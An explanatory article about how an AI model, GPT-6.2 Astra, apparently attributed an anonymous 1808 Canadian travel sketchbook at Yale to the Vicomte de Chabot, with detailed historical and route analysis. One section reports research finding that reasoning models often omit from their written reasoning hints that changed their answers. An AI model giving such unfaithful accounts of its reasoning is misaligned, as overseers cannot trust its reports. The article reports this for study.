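# How GPT-6.2 Astra identified the artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook at Yale

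## What is the sketchbook, and why was its maker unknown?

In November 2026 the Canadian historian Mark Humphries reported that an AI model had identified the maker of an unsigned book of travel drawings from 1808. The book belongs to Yale University's Beinecke Rare Book & Manuscript Library. Humphries had access to the model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Astra), before its release. After 22 minutes Astra named a French nobleman, the Vicomte de Chabot, and pointed to a little-known diary that could be used to check the answer. Humphries obtained copies of the diary and found that it supported the identification.

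An attribution is a reasoned judgement that a particular person made an unsigned work. The usual evidence is the handwriting, the subjects and dates of the pictures, and the record of who has owned the work. The sketchbook had a little of each, but for years none of it led Humphries to a name.

### The book and its route

The sketchbook, which Yale keeps under the shelfmark WA MSS S-4271, has a mottled leather cover and 84 pages. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, counts 34 pages with pictures, some in pencil and ink and some in watercolour. Most of them have a caption, and only three have a date. The short captions are the only handwriting, so there is no running text in which the traveller might have named a companion, a ship or an employer.

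The handwriting is distinctive enough to recognise. The capitals run forward under the line, and the d's have long tails that curl back over the whole word. Someone who already had a letter or diary by the sketchbook's maker could see the match, perhaps from a handful of words. But catalogues can't be searched by handwriting, so unless the searcher already recognises it, the handwriting can only be used to check a name found some other way.

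The pictures follow a journey. The artist began the book in March 1808, and it opens with the shore of Newfoundland seen from a passing ship. Next come people and landscapes of Lower Canada, the British colony that is now Quebec. These include the fortifications at Chambly, a few churches, and a house southeast of Montreal that belonged to Sir John Johnson, a New Yorker who had fought for the Crown in the American Revolution. Then the artist turned west. A view of Chaudière Falls, at what is now Ottawa, is dated 8 June, and after it comes the entrance of a river. By folio 17 the artist had reached Lake Huron and was drawing the British fort on St. Joseph's Island. The artist went as far as Fort William, on Lake Superior, and then returned to Montreal.

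The order of the drawings gives some clues about the artist. The first drawing shows Newfoundland from the deck of a ship, so the artist had probably just crossed the Atlantic. The artist then drew a country house, old fortifications and churches before going up the Ottawa River, and was probably sightseeing, as visitors do. That fits a gentleman on tour or an army officer better than a hired canoeman. It would also fit a Montreal merchant on his way home from London, so the order of the drawings rules out some kinds of people as unlikely but isn't enough to identify the artist.

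### What took people to Fort William

In 1808, what later became Canada was a group of scattered British colonies and territories. In *Colonial Identities*, a volume of documents from the National Archives of Canada, Wilson (1988) describes an economy that at first depended mainly on furs and fish but had expanded into timber, grain and shipbuilding well before 1815. Wilson also notes that before 1791 "Canada" meant Quebec and much of present-day Ontario. In 1791 Britain divided that territory into Lower Canada and Upper Canada, and the artist's route ran through both.

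West of Montreal, most outsiders still travelled for the fur trade. The dominant firm was the North West Company, a partnership between Montreal merchants and traders who lived in the interior. It shipped cloth, metal goods, gunpowder and liquor west by canoe, exchanged them for furs with Indigenous hunters and trappers, and brought the furs back by the same route. Hired French Canadians, known as voyageurs, did the paddling and carrying. According to York University's page *Carolyn Podruchny*, about a historian who wrote a book on the voyageurs, they travelled from Montreal to the Great Lakes, the Great Plains, the northern woodlands and the subarctic.

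The canoes went up the Ottawa River, past Chaudière Falls, where the crews had to unload and carry everything around the drop. They turned onto the Mattawa River, crossed to Lake Nipissing and went down the French River to Lake Huron. From there they kept to the sheltered water along the north shore to St. Joseph's Island and the rapids at Sault Ste. Marie, then followed the coast of Lake Superior to Fort William, in what is now Thunder Bay.

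The ice-free season was too short for one crew to carry goods from Montreal to the far posts and bring furs back in the same year, so the company split the journey at Fort William. Each summer, canoes from Montreal met brigades from the interior there, the crews swapped cargoes, and the partners held their annual business meeting. The company had moved this gathering in 1803 from Grand Portage, which lay on the American side of the border, and in 1807 it named the new post after William McGillivray, the head of the firm. A traveller who was at Chaudière Falls on 8 June 1808 could expect to reach Fort William during the summer meeting. The date therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the artist travelled with the company's canoes, as a guest or on business.

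### Why the drawings matter

Humphries values the sketchbook because it is the only visual record of several places on the Great Lakes that were gone a few years later. The clearest case is Fort St. Joseph, which the British army began building in 1796, when it had to hand over the older post at Michilimackinac to the United States. For some years it was the most westerly British garrison in the region. The Canadian War Museum's *The Canadian War* describes the War of 1812, from the Canadian side, as a series of American invasions and occasional occupations that each ended in withdrawal. One expedition reached upper Lake Huron in July 1814 and burned Fort St. Joseph, which its garrison had left two years before. It also burned the North West Company's post at Sault Ste. Marie, beside the rapids that every canoe bound for Lake Superior had to pass.

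The fort thus had a working life of less than twenty years, in a place few people with paints and leisure ever visited. Humphries went there with his family in the summer of 2019. It is now a museum and archaeological site at the southern tip of the island, about ninety minutes by road from Sault Ste. Marie, and visitors can walk around the foundations that archaeologists have uncovered. In *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), his second post on the case, he recalls being struck by how few pictures from the time had survived. The gap had a practical cost, since nobody was sure what some of the buildings had been for. The drawing in the sketchbook has labels on many of them. (He later sent a copy of it to Parks Canada, with consequences he did not hear about for years.)

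Other people drew this region in the same decade. Edward Walsh, a doctor with the British 49th Regiment, left sixteen colour plates that the William L. Clements Library in Michigan indexes under Lake Huron, Lake Superior, canoes, ships and British soldiers. Walsh's *Sketches from nature made in Upper Canada*, from 1803 to 1805, has a hand-decorated title page, and its title gives his name, degree and regiment. The 1808 sketchbook has no such title, so Humphries and Astra had to find out who made it.

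### How the book came to Yale

Provenance, the record of who has owned an object, is often the easiest way to identify the maker of an unsigned book, because a family that keeps a grandfather's sketches usually remembers who drew them. It didn't help with this sketchbook, which had been in private hands for decades and was already anonymous when Yale acquired it.

Humphries's two posts differ on when Yale bought the sketchbook and from whom, though the attribution depends on neither detail. According to the first, Yale bought it from an antiquarian bookseller in 2020. According to the second, Yale acquired it from a private collector less than two years before December 2022, which would put the sale in late December 2020 at the earliest. The two descriptions of the seller may both be right, because a bookseller can sell on a collector's behalf. The two dates can both be right only if the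 sale took place in the last days of December 2020. Yale's acquisition record is the proper authority, and Humphries's posts support only a date of "around the end of 2020".

Few people could have seen the drawings, which helps explain why their maker stayed unknown. While the book was in private hands, historians had no ordinary way to come across it. When Humphries wrote to Parks Canada in December 2022, it was in Yale's catalogue but not yet online, and he was working from scans the library had sent him. Anyone can now browse the pages on the library's site. Although the book was two centuries old, researchers had been able to work on the problem for only about six years when Astra got to it, and for part of that time they had to know to ask for the images.

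### The historian who went looking

Humphries is a professor of history at Wilfrid Laurier University in Waterloo, Ontario. He took his doctorate in 2009 and made his name in a different field. Wilfrid Laurier University's page *Mark Humphries* lists work on the influenza pandemic of 1918, public health and shell shock in the Canadian army, and a project that digitised the files of more than 100,000 Canadian veterans of the First World War. Punto Informatico's *GPT 6.2 Astra risolve un mistero storico in 20 minuti* (2026) reports that this project also led him to language models, and that the turning point was discovering that they could read handwriting.

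He came to the sketchbook with a lot of relevant experience. He now studies the social history of the fur trade, especially the lives of the voyageurs and their families. These people left few papers of their own, so he pieces their lives together from parish registers, notaries' records, contracts, account books, traders' journals and genealogical databases. An older profile on the history site Bunk describes him building a research assistant on OpenAI's earlier models to trace traders who appear only briefly in the documents.

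He had also just solved another authorship problem. While reconstructing voyageurs' family networks, Humphries found that Edward Augustus Kendall, an English writer of children's books, had written the memoir attributed to the merchant Alexander Henry (1739–1824). Henry supplied the British army during its conquest of New France, went west to trade as soon as Montreal fell, and later helped found the North West Company. The memoir, *Travels and Adventures in Canada and the Indian Territories*, came out in 1809 and became a standard source, famous for its eyewitness account of the Ojibwa capture of Fort Michilimackinac. Kendall stole Henry's journals and made up most of the text, according to *The Strange Tale of Alexander Henry*, the University of Waterloo's notice for a talk by Humphries in February 2026.

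Doubts about that book's authorship were old. *Alexander Henry's Mixed-Blood Sons* recounts that John Thomas Lee argued in 1912 that Henry "never penned the work bearing his name". Humphries did not publish the case for Kendall until 2022, although the book is one of the best known in the field, and Besner's encyclopedia entry, *Travels and Adventures in Canada and the Indian Territories*, gives Henry as the author. Investigators of that book had a whole memoir's worth of prose to examine, while those studying the sketchbook had only captions.

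In 2022, while working on the Henry question, Humphries came across an entry in the Beinecke's catalogue for an anonymous sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William and back. He spent many hours over the following years trying to identify its maker, without success.

The maker was hard to identify mostly because there were so many candidates. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) puts the number of people who travelled this route in the early nineteenth century in the thousands. That is a loose figure from a trade site, and most of these travellers must have been voyageurs, whom the opening pages of the sketchbook already make unlikely. Humphries gave a more useful number to Business Insider, in an interview relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026). He said the documents that Astra consulted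 mention hundreds of people, whom a human investigator would have to check one at a time. Checking each one means finding out where the person was in March, in early June and through the summer of 1808, and then, if the dates allow it, finding a sample of their handwriting.

If the artist was a visitor, the records that fur-trade historians know best would not have helped much either. A voyageur signed a contract before he left Montreal (Wilson reproduces one from 1787), and it may survive in a notary's papers, but a gentleman travelling as a guest signed no such contract. He might appear in one line of his host's diary, or in family papers on another continent that a historian of Lake Superior would have little reason to search.

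When Humphries began testing Astra in late October 2026, he could not find its limits with ordinary tasks, so he gave it the sketchbook, a task he thought would be impossible. In his first post, he thought it unlikely that a human could replicate what Astra did. He later told Business Insider that people could have done the same research, but that it would have taken years and probably nobody would choose to spend them on this. His later view seems the better one for a small sketchbook with a narrow readership.

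## What was the model asked to do, and what record is there of its 22 minutes?

Humphries began testing in late October, using ChatGPT's consumer desktop app for Windows. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the public release to 17 November, a week before Humphries published his first post on the sketchbook. Paying users could therefore try the same question when the post came out.

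### The daybook

One of the jobs Humphries gave Astra before the sketchbook was to correct a transcription of the Shipboy & Henry daybook. (A daybook is a merchant's record of sales, entered as they happen.) The transcription filled 8,002 spreadsheet rows, and Astra had 353 images to check it against.

Such a transcription is difficult because an old 3 can look like an 8, but the arithmetic can often settle which it is. Humphries reports that Astra checked quantities, prices, subtotals and account totals against one another and made corrections accordingly. Suppose a line records three yards of cloth at 6 shillings and 8 pence a yard. With 12 pence to the shilling and 20 shillings to the pound, that comes to one pound. A transcriber who misread the price as 6 shillings and 3 pence would get 18 shillings and 9 pence, which doesn't match the pound at the end of the line.

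GPT-6.2 Astra worked through thousands of these figures in a few hours. Humphries had already tried the job on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and on Anthropic's Fable 5, and thought both were less thorough and less competent.

Results like this made him willing to trust Astra with something harder. They are good evidence that the model can read old handwriting and stay on a long task, but weaker evidence that it can attribute a drawing. A ledger's sums can be used to check its numbers, though not the spelling of customers' names. The sketchbook's captions have no such check, so a wrong name would not show up as an error on the page.

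### The question

Humphries asked Astra to identify the sketchbook's creator. In his second post, he explains that he wanted an obscure but bounded problem with no solution online. This one was bounded because the answer is a single name and a limited number of people travelled that route in the summer of 1808.

The condition that no solution be online matters more. If the answer is in a model's training data, or the model can find it with one search, the test measures very little. Humphries couldn't be sure at the time that nobody had posted a solution, but he turned out to be right. Two museum historians had already identified the same artist but had not put the name online.

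Two months earlier, another historian had published a checklist for choosing problems of this kind. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, asks whether experts have already identified the problem, whether the data are all digitised and accessible, and, most importantly in his view, whether anyone could clearly prove or disprove a proposed answer. Humphries had good reason to expect a failure, because the sketchbook would have done badly on this checklist. Its pages were on Yale's site, but nobody knew whether the evidence needed to identify the artist was online too, or whether anything existed that could test a proposed name.

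He also tried other questions about fur-trade sources, some of which brought only qualified guesses, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s latest model cracked a historical mystery*, a reprint of an interview with the technology site TechCrunch. The run is his best result from several attempts, so it can't show how often Astra would succeed.

Humphries describes his prompting as minimal, and neither Radar Digital nor Ammon News quotes the prompt. The most specific press description is in Geekweek Interia's Polish article *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika*. According to the article, he gave the model a digital version of the sketchbook and asked it to find sources. The digital version could have been a link to Yale's site, the scans that the library had sent him, or both.

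The Polish article isn't very reliable, though. It says Astra found the diary in Humphries's doctoral thesis, but the thesis was by another historian, Juliette Reboul. If Humphries did ask for sources, that might help explain why Astra's answer cited a diary, but one sentence in a careless article is weak evidence that he did.

The missing wording would be a serious problem if Humphries had known the answer, because the way he asked could have hinted at it. He didn't know it, so he could not have steered Astra towards Chabot. He could still have narrowed the field, for instance by listing the candidates he had ruled out over the years, but a prompt with that much help probably wouldn't be described as minimal.

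### Tools and timing

We can only partly infer which tools Astra had. Humphries writes that it used publicly available primary and secondary sources, which almost certainly means that it could search the web and open what it found. OpenAI's descriptions are consistent with this but don't confirm it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra a "frontier model for your hardest projects" and has headings on professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but none on historical research. OpenAI is more explicit about the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which it says can conduct online research, fill in web forms and analyse data. GPT-6.2 Astra presumably kept those abilities.

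Anyone who repeats the test may not be using quite the same model. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI believes some early reviewers missed last-minute improvements. It is unclear whether Humphries ran the sketchbook question before or after those changes.

Radar Digital and *GPT-6.2 Astra знайшла автора загадкових малюнків, над якими історики билися два століття* (Флячик, 2026), an article for a Ukrainian broadcaster, both give the length of the run as 22 minutes and one second. A figure that exact probably comes from a timer in the app. It covers the work up to Astra's answer, but not the time Humphries spent getting copies of the diary, comparing them with the drawings, and writing. He said in the interview that Ammon News reprinted that the writing took him about three full working days.

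Astra is very unlikely to have looked up the hundreds of people mentioned in its documents one after another, with a search and some reading for each. If there were 300 of them, 22 minutes would have allowed a little over four seconds per person. The timing alone doesn't show whether Astra dismissed most of them as it read, ran many searches at once, or never considered most of them.

### How a model works on a question like this

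A language model only produces text, so to do research it needs a program, in this case the ChatGPT app, to carry out its requests. The model writes a search query in a set format, and the program runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then writes its next request, perhaps to open one of the documents, and this repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a request.

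Software typically divides each picture into small patches and converts them into numbers, which the model processes along with the words. This lets the model read a caption and also use what the picture shows, such as a fort beside a lake.

Nobody plans the search in advance. The model usually writes out some reasoning between requests, where it can drop a candidate whose dates don't fit or take up a name that has just appeared in a document. Training on a very large body of text may also have exposed the model to obscure books and theses, which can influence the names it tries before it opens any document. From the outside, it is hard to tell whether the model found a name in a document or partly recalled it from training and then found a document to support it.

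All this describes such systems in general. It is safe to assume the run followed the same broad pattern, but the pattern doesn't show which searches Astra made or in what order.

### What the public account rests on

A full record of the run would contain the prompt, every search, every document Astra opened, and the final answer. An outsider could then see whether Astra examined all 34 illustrated pages or relied mainly on Yale's catalogue entry, which other people it considered, and whether Humphries intervened.

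The press coverage contains very little of this. Radar Digital retells his first post, while Ammon News and 凤凰网 carry versions of interviews with him. The articles agree because they all rely on his account, so they don't corroborate one another. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted the story and praised the model for solving a major historical mystery, but that adds no evidence about the session.

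The results of the run are the easiest part to check because they don't depend on Humphries's memory of the session. The sketchbook is on Yale's site, the diary exists, and Reboul's thesis cites it.

Humphries says that he prompted Astra only minimally and that it worked autonomously for 22 minutes. These details rest on his word. There is no particular reason to doubt him. Early access to the new model might have made him a little generous, but he also published what he disliked about it. He told Business Insider that he doesn't use AI to write, so the account is presumably his own and not Astra's summary of its work.

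It is harder to establish how Astra got from one document to the next, because Humphries could see only what the app displayed and what Astra wrote in its answer. A model's account of its own reasoning is an imperfect guide to how it reached its answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They slipped hints into questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are much older than Astra, so the percentages don't carry over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a far more recent model, still warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and it lists the limits of the company's monitoring among the reasons for care.

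An accurate account of how Astra reached Chabot could therefore still omit something, such as Astra's prior familiarity with the name from training. That wouldn't weaken the attribution, which can be checked by comparing the diary with the sketchbook. Humphries's broader claim, that Astra developed a hypothesis from limited evidence, is more vulnerable to such an omission because it concerns what happened during the run.

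### Answers like riddles

Even the final answer may have needed interpreting. Humphries found that Astra sometimes wrote "riddle-like answers" that seemed wrong at first but were technically correct. He compares them to a legal disclaimer written in a friendly, colloquial voice. In his experience, the underlying work was always sound.

Humphries noticed the odd prose when Astra had to report a result from incomplete evidence or answer despite being unable to complete the task. He guesses, based on intuition, that post-training caused it. This is the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, often by rewarding good answers. If OpenAI focused that stage on tasks with definite solutions, such as mathematical proofs, Astra might handle inconclusive results awkwardly. Humphries adds that such prose would be a warning sign in mathematics, but that historians often have to work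 with incomplete evidence.

The guess is plausible, but he gives no evidence from the training. Keverenge reports that other early testers also complained of confusing responses, along with unproductive loops and tasks that the model ended too soon, so some of the oddity may have a more ordinary explanation, that the version they tested was unfinished. Someone could test this by giving the released model pairs of similar questions, one with enough evidence and one without, and comparing the prose of its answers.

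Humphries associates the riddling style with results like attributions, so it matters how firmly Astra stated its conclusion. In the body of his post, he writes that Astra predicted the diary would prove its hypothesis if someone examined it. This describes the result more accurately than his title, in which Astra solves the mystery. After 22 minutes, Astra had a name, some reasons for it, and a reference to a diary it had not read.

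## How did the model get from the drawings to one name?

The argument that Chabot was the artist has two parts. The drawings limit who the artist could have been, and an entry in a Montreal merchant's diary puts Chabot on the artist's route in the right week. The argument depends only on documents and dates, so readers can follow it without knowing the order of Astra's searches.

### What the drawings rule out

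In the spring of 1808 the artist was on a ship passing Newfoundland. The sketchbook begins in March, but ice normally kept ships from Britain out of the St Lawrence until late April or early May. So either the ship stopped first at an ice-free port such as Halifax, or the artist started the book in March and drew Newfoundland several weeks later. Either way, the artist spent the winter outside Lower Canada. That rules out most of the people in the fur trade's records, since a man who had spent the winter trading near Lake Winnipeg or keeping accounts in Montreal was not at sea that spring.

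So the artist was in Lower Canada before June and had time for excursions, because Chambly and Sir John Johnson's house are both across the St Lawrence from Montreal and neither is on the way to Lake Superior. Johnson ran the Indian Department, which managed the government's relations with Indigenous nations, and was one of the most prominent people in the colony. The artist could have sketched his house from the road, but a newcomer who went to see it had probably brought a letter of introduction to somebody.

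The strongest constraint is the date at Chaudière Falls, 8 June, because the artist wrote it down. Any candidate who was in Quebec or already on Lake Huron that day is ruled out, however well the other evidence fits.

The artist also went on to Fort William and came back to Montreal. Clerks and partners with posts in the interior continued west from Fort William and spent the winter inland. Soldiers joining the garrison on St. Joseph's Island had no reason to go past it. The people who regularly made the round trip in one summer were canoemen on seasonal contracts, the Montreal partners who went up to run the annual meeting, and anyone they brought along.

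Finally, the artist had paints, some skill and free time. The crew of a canoe brigade had little free time, because they started before dawn and did the carrying at every portage. A passenger had nothing to do during the carrying, and a long portage beside a waterfall was a good place to sit and draw. Skill is a weaker clue to who the artist was. Drawing was a normal part of a genteel education, and military academies taught it because officers needed to record ground and fortifications, but a clerk could have taught himself.

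Humphries gives the title of the drawing on folio 17 as "Fort at St. Joseph's". If he copied that from the page, the artist captioned the picture in English, which is a small clue against the artist being French. A case for a French nobleman would need to explain why he used English.

### How many people that leaves

The figure of thousands of travellers on this route covers several decades. Alexander Mackenzie, a former partner in the North West Company, provides a better guide to a single summer. He counted five clerks, 18 guides and 350 canoemen who made the summer trip from Montreal in the late 1790s. About 94% of them were canoemen. The company had merged with a rival by 1808, so the numbers that year may have been different, but the proportions are useful.

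Excluding the canoemen and guides leaves a few clerks, plus the partners and guests, whom Mackenzie didn't count. Together they may have numbered a couple of dozen. Other traders also used the Ottawa River, but Fort William was the North West Company's own post, so a traveller with no connection to the firm was unlikely to go there and back.

Nobody has a list of those couple of dozen people, so the problem was harder than this makes it look. A researcher has only the hundreds of names in the documents. Many of these are just surnames, and many men in the fur trade shared a surname. The company had several Frasers, McKays and McGillivrays, so even working out who a "Mr. McKay" was can take an afternoon.

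Edward Walsh, the army doctor who had drawn Lake Huron a few years earlier, is an example of a candidate someone would have to check. He could draw, he knew the region, and as an officer he could easily have been on a ship in the spring of 1808. Britain had sent extra regiments to its North American colonies after a naval clash with the United States in 1807, so the ships of 1808 carried many officers. To rule Walsh out, someone would have to find where he was on 8 June. If he was in Canada, the next step would be to compare the handwriting on his title page with the captions in the sketchbook. This might take a day for a man with a well-documented career, and longer for an obscure one.

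Neither Radar Digital nor 凤凰网 names a candidate whom Astra considered and dropped. Geekweek Interia says the model narrowed a list of people until it reached Chabot, but any successful search could be described that way. The case for Chabot would be much stronger if Astra seriously considered, say, five other guests of the company and found that each was elsewhere on 8 June than if he was the first person who fitted.

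A researcher can also avoid most of the checking by starting with the date. Someone at Chaudière Falls on 8 June must have left Montreal a few days before, so the researcher can look for anyone in Montreal who recorded arrivals and departures that week, and read only those pages. A model that has the text of a diary can do this in seconds. That would explain the short run, though nobody has reported that Astra worked this way.

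### Frobisher's entry for 6 June

The clue that singles out Chabot comes from the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader. According to Radar Digital, Frobisher wrote on 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. Radar Digital calls this the first clue, which may mean that Astra found it first or only that it comes first in the article.

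Frobisher was well placed to notice this. He had come to Canada from Yorkshire, traded in the interior with his brothers, and helped to found the North West Company. By 1808 he had been retired for about ten years and often entertained guests at Beaver Hall, his large house. The McCord Stewart Museum in Montreal holds a diary he kept from 1806 to 1810, which is probably the one Astra used. It is largely a record of his dinners, so it would likely mention a visiting vicomte.

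It isn't clear what form of the entry Astra read. Astra can't open a paper volume in a museum, so somebody must have made at least this part of the text available to it digitally. It may have read a scan or transcription of the whole diary, in which case it had to pick out one line from several years of entries about dinners and recognize that it mattered. Or it may have read a book or article that quotes the line, perhaps with a note on who Chabot was. In that case an earlier historian had already connected the name with the journey, and Astra had only to connect the journey with the sketchbook. Either would be useful research, but the first would be more impressive.

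Radar Digital only paraphrases the entry, and the exact wording matters because Chabot is an ordinary surname in Quebec. If Frobisher wrote "Vicomte de Chabot", the identification is easy. If he wrote only "Chabot", a reader has to infer that he meant the nobleman, mainly from the company Chabot was keeping, since a retired magnate was unlikely to record a hired paddler's departure by name. The original would also show whether Frobisher listed anyone else in the party. It might even record Chabot dining with him in May, which would put Chabot in Montreal before June and satisfy another of the constraints.

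We can tell where the party was going from the two companions. McGillivray, the head of the North West Company, normally went to Fort William each summer for the partners' meeting and then returned to Montreal. He was a Scot who had joined the company as a clerk in 1784 and taken over twenty years later, when his uncle Simon McTavish died. McKay was almost certainly the trader of that name who had spent years around Lake Winnipeg and become a partner. In the War of 1812 he led the force that captured Prairie du Chien, on the upper Mississippi.

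Frobisher's entry is much more useful because it names McGillivray as well as Chabot, since "the interior" could mean almost anywhere west of Montreal. Chabot left with McGillivray in early June, so he was very probably going to Fort William by the Ottawa River. He could also have returned the same season, because McGillivray would be going back. The drawings follow the same route out and back.

### From Montreal to Chaudière Falls in two days

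Frobisher's entry is for 6 June, and the artist dated the drawing of the falls 8 June. Two days is a short time for the distance, so it's worth checking whether a canoe could have covered it.

Westbound canoes started from Lachine, above the rapids and about 14 kilometres by road from Montreal. Chaudière Falls is roughly 180 kilometres upstream from there. On the way, the crews had to tow the canoes or carry the cargo past the Long Sault, a string of rapids.

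A loaded freight canoe was too slow. Freight brigades generally took six to eight weeks to travel the roughly 1,700 kilometres from Lachine to Fort William, or 30 to 40 kilometres a day. At that rate, they would have taken five or six days to reach the falls from Lachine. A brigade that left on 6 June would have arrived on about the 11th, and an artist travelling with one would have had to leave on the 2nd or 3rd to get there in time.

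But the head of the company didn't travel with the freight. Partners in a hurry took a light canoe, which had a strong crew and hardly any cargo. Suppose such a canoe averaged 6 kilometres an hour, allowing for the current, and the crew paddled for 12 hours a day. It would cover 72 kilometres a day and reach the falls in two and a half days:

180 km ÷ (6 km/h × 12 h per day) = 2.5 days

The dates fit, but only narrowly. A party that left Lachine early on 6 June would arrive around the middle of 8 June. If it left at midday, it would arrive on the evening of the 8th, with some light left for drawing.

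The calculation assumes a speed, which can be roughly checked against Chabot's own diary. Radar Digital reports that the diary, which Humphries obtained later, records his arrival at Fort St. Joseph on 18 June. The fort is roughly 950 kilometres from Lachine, so the party covered about 80 kilometres a day over twelve days. That is a light canoe's pace, and a little faster than the calculation requires.

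The comparison is good evidence because the dates could easily have conflicted. Frobisher's entry allows only two or three dates at the falls, and the artist wrote one of them. If the artist had written 6 June, Chabot could not have made the drawing on this trip. A date of 20 June would have been almost as hard to explain, since McGillivray's party would have been far to the west by then.

The same calculation is less useful for ruling out other people. Freight canoes that had left Lachine around 2 June would have been at the falls on about the same day. June was the busy season on the river, so several parties might have been waiting at the portage together.

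### Who the Vicomte de Chabot was

Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot came from one of the great noble families of France. The Peerage, a genealogical website, lists his birth year as 1780, so he was about nine when the Revolution began and 27 or 28 when he left Montreal with McGillivray.

In *Isabella de Rohan-Chabot*, the Dictionary of Irish Biography entry on Chabot's wife, Murphy describes him as an émigré officer, one who had left France because of the Revolution, living in London. Murphy calls him Louis William, which is partly the same name, since Guillaume is French for William. His title, his wife and the month of their wedding all match The Peerage, so this is the same man. Anyone searching for him has to allow for both versions of his name.

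His home in London fits the first drawing. A resident of Montreal would need some separate reason to have been at sea that spring.

Murphy also helps explain the English caption. Chabot's father was the comte de Jarnac, and his mother was Elizabeth Smyth, from Tinna Park in County Wicklow. A man with an Irish mother, a home in London and a career among British officers could well have labelled his drawings in English. This removes an objection to Chabot but adds little to the case for him, because most of the other plausible travellers also wrote English.

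His military service is more useful. Radar Digital reports that he had served in the British Army, and Murphy says that he fought in the Peninsular War, Britain's campaign against Napoleon in Portugal and Spain, and rose to major-general. Britain was at war with France in 1808, so a Frenchman with no British connections who travelled around a British colony drawing its fortifications would have aroused suspicion. An émigré officer could expect a welcome at Chambly and Fort St. Joseph, and introductions to people like Johnson and Frobisher. He may also have learned to draw in his training, but none of the biographical accounts mentions it.

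Neither Murphy nor Radar Digital gives his regiment or his rank in 1808. If he was on leave, he could have spent the summer as McGillivray's guest, but if he was on duty he would have needed a reason to go. The army might have wanted a fresh look at its western posts, since war with the United States was a real possibility. The printed Army Lists of those years should show his regiment, and regimental returns might show whether he was absent.

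On 1 June 1809 Chabot married Lady Isabella FitzGerald, a daughter of the second Duke of Leinster, so he had to be back across the Atlantic by then. A traveller who returned to Montreal in late summer could catch a ship from Quebec before the river froze and be in London months before the wedding. A stay of only one season also fits the few traces he left in Canada.

Isabella's diary might provide a further check. According to Murphy, she kept it from 1806 to 1825. If she already knew Chabot in 1808, she may have noted when he sailed or came home. If they met later, even a remark about his past travels would be independent of the fur-trade records.

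Chabot's daughter Olivia married Jules de Lasteyrie, a grandson of the marquis de Lafayette, and lived at Lagrange, the Lafayette family's château near Paris. A descendant, whom Murphy identifies as the comte de Chambrun of Lagrange, found Isabella's diary in 1984. So the family's papers were more likely to be with Lafayette's than in Ireland or London, where a historian might look for them under Chabot.

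The usual year of death, 1875, may be wrong. The Peerage gives that year for Chabot, which would make him about 95, and also gives 22 March 1875 for his son Philippe, a diplomat who held the same title. A genealogist could easily have copied the son's date onto the father, though both men may have died that year. Radar Digital repeats 1780 to 1875, but a 2026 article is weak confirmation of a genealogy. The year of death doesn't affect anything about the sketchbook, because Chabot was alive and in his late twenties in 1808 either way.

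Murphy doesn't mention Canada, and The Peerage lists only births, marriages and deaths. These biographies alone would never have led anyone to the sketchbook. They show that Chabot could have made the trip and was the right sort of person to make it, but the same was true of many well-connected young officers. Without his own diary, the best evidence that he went is one entry by Frobisher.

### Other people in the same party

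Frobisher's entry shows that Chabot left Montreal at the right time, with people bound for the right place. There was no such evidence for the hundreds of other names. The entry doesn't show that he had a sketchbook with him. McGillivray, McKay and a crew of paddlers left in the same party, and Frobisher may have omitted other passengers.

Chabot is a better candidate than either of his named companions. McGillivray, as head of a Montreal firm, would normally spend the spring there preparing the season's goods and canoes, and would be unlikely to fill the first pages of a book with sights around his own city. McKay knew the country well, and to him the falls were a place to unload rather than something to draw. But these arguments rest on character and habit, and either man could have taken up drawing. McGillivray would be easy to check because many of his letters survive, so anyone could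 compare his handwriting with the captions.

An unnamed passenger is harder to exclude. Suppose McGillivray had invited two guests that summer, both recently arrived from London, and Frobisher had dined with only one of them. The dates, the route and the round trip would fit the second guest as well as they fit Chabot. More evidence about the party's movements wouldn't show which of the two made the drawings. Settling that would require a sample of Chabot's handwriting, or something he had written about making them.

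## How did the model find a diary that could test the name?

Chabot kept a diary in Canada in 1808 that could supply the missing evidence. Radar Digital reports that Astra learned of the diary from a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by the historian Juliette Reboul.

### A thesis about refugees

*French Emigration in Great-Britain in Response to the French Revolution* (Reboul, 2014) examines how people who fled France after 1789 lived alongside their British hosts, and what each group picked up from the other. Earlier accounts relied heavily on memoirs that returned nobles wrote long afterwards. Reboul also used passports, newspaper advertisements and private letters.

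Chabot's father, the comte de Jarnac, left an unpublished memoir and many letters to his son. Reboul learned from them that the count had taken up tea, never missed a performance of *Macbeth* with a certain actress in it, and in 1813 wanted to buy a fifty-volume Voltaire for five pounds.

Chabot appears mostly as the son who became anglicised. He grew up in Ireland with the Duke of Leinster's children, became a dandy and converted to Anglicanism, one of only two converts Reboul found. His father complained that he wouldn't read, and once scolded him for writing endearments in English instead of French. Since he slipped into English even when writing to his father, he could easily have captioned his drawings in it.

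Reboul also calls his wife Isabella his childhood friend, which makes her diary a more promising place to look for his departure and return.

Reboul probably left the diary in a footnote because Canada was outside her subject. She was reading the family's papers to learn about exile, and the journal of an émigré who served in the British army would have been useful to her wherever he had served. How much credit Astra deserves depends partly on the wording of the footnote, which Radar Digital doesn't quote. A note that described a journey through Canada in 1808 would have pointed almost directly to the sketchbook, while one that gave only a name and a shelfmark would have left Astra more to work out.

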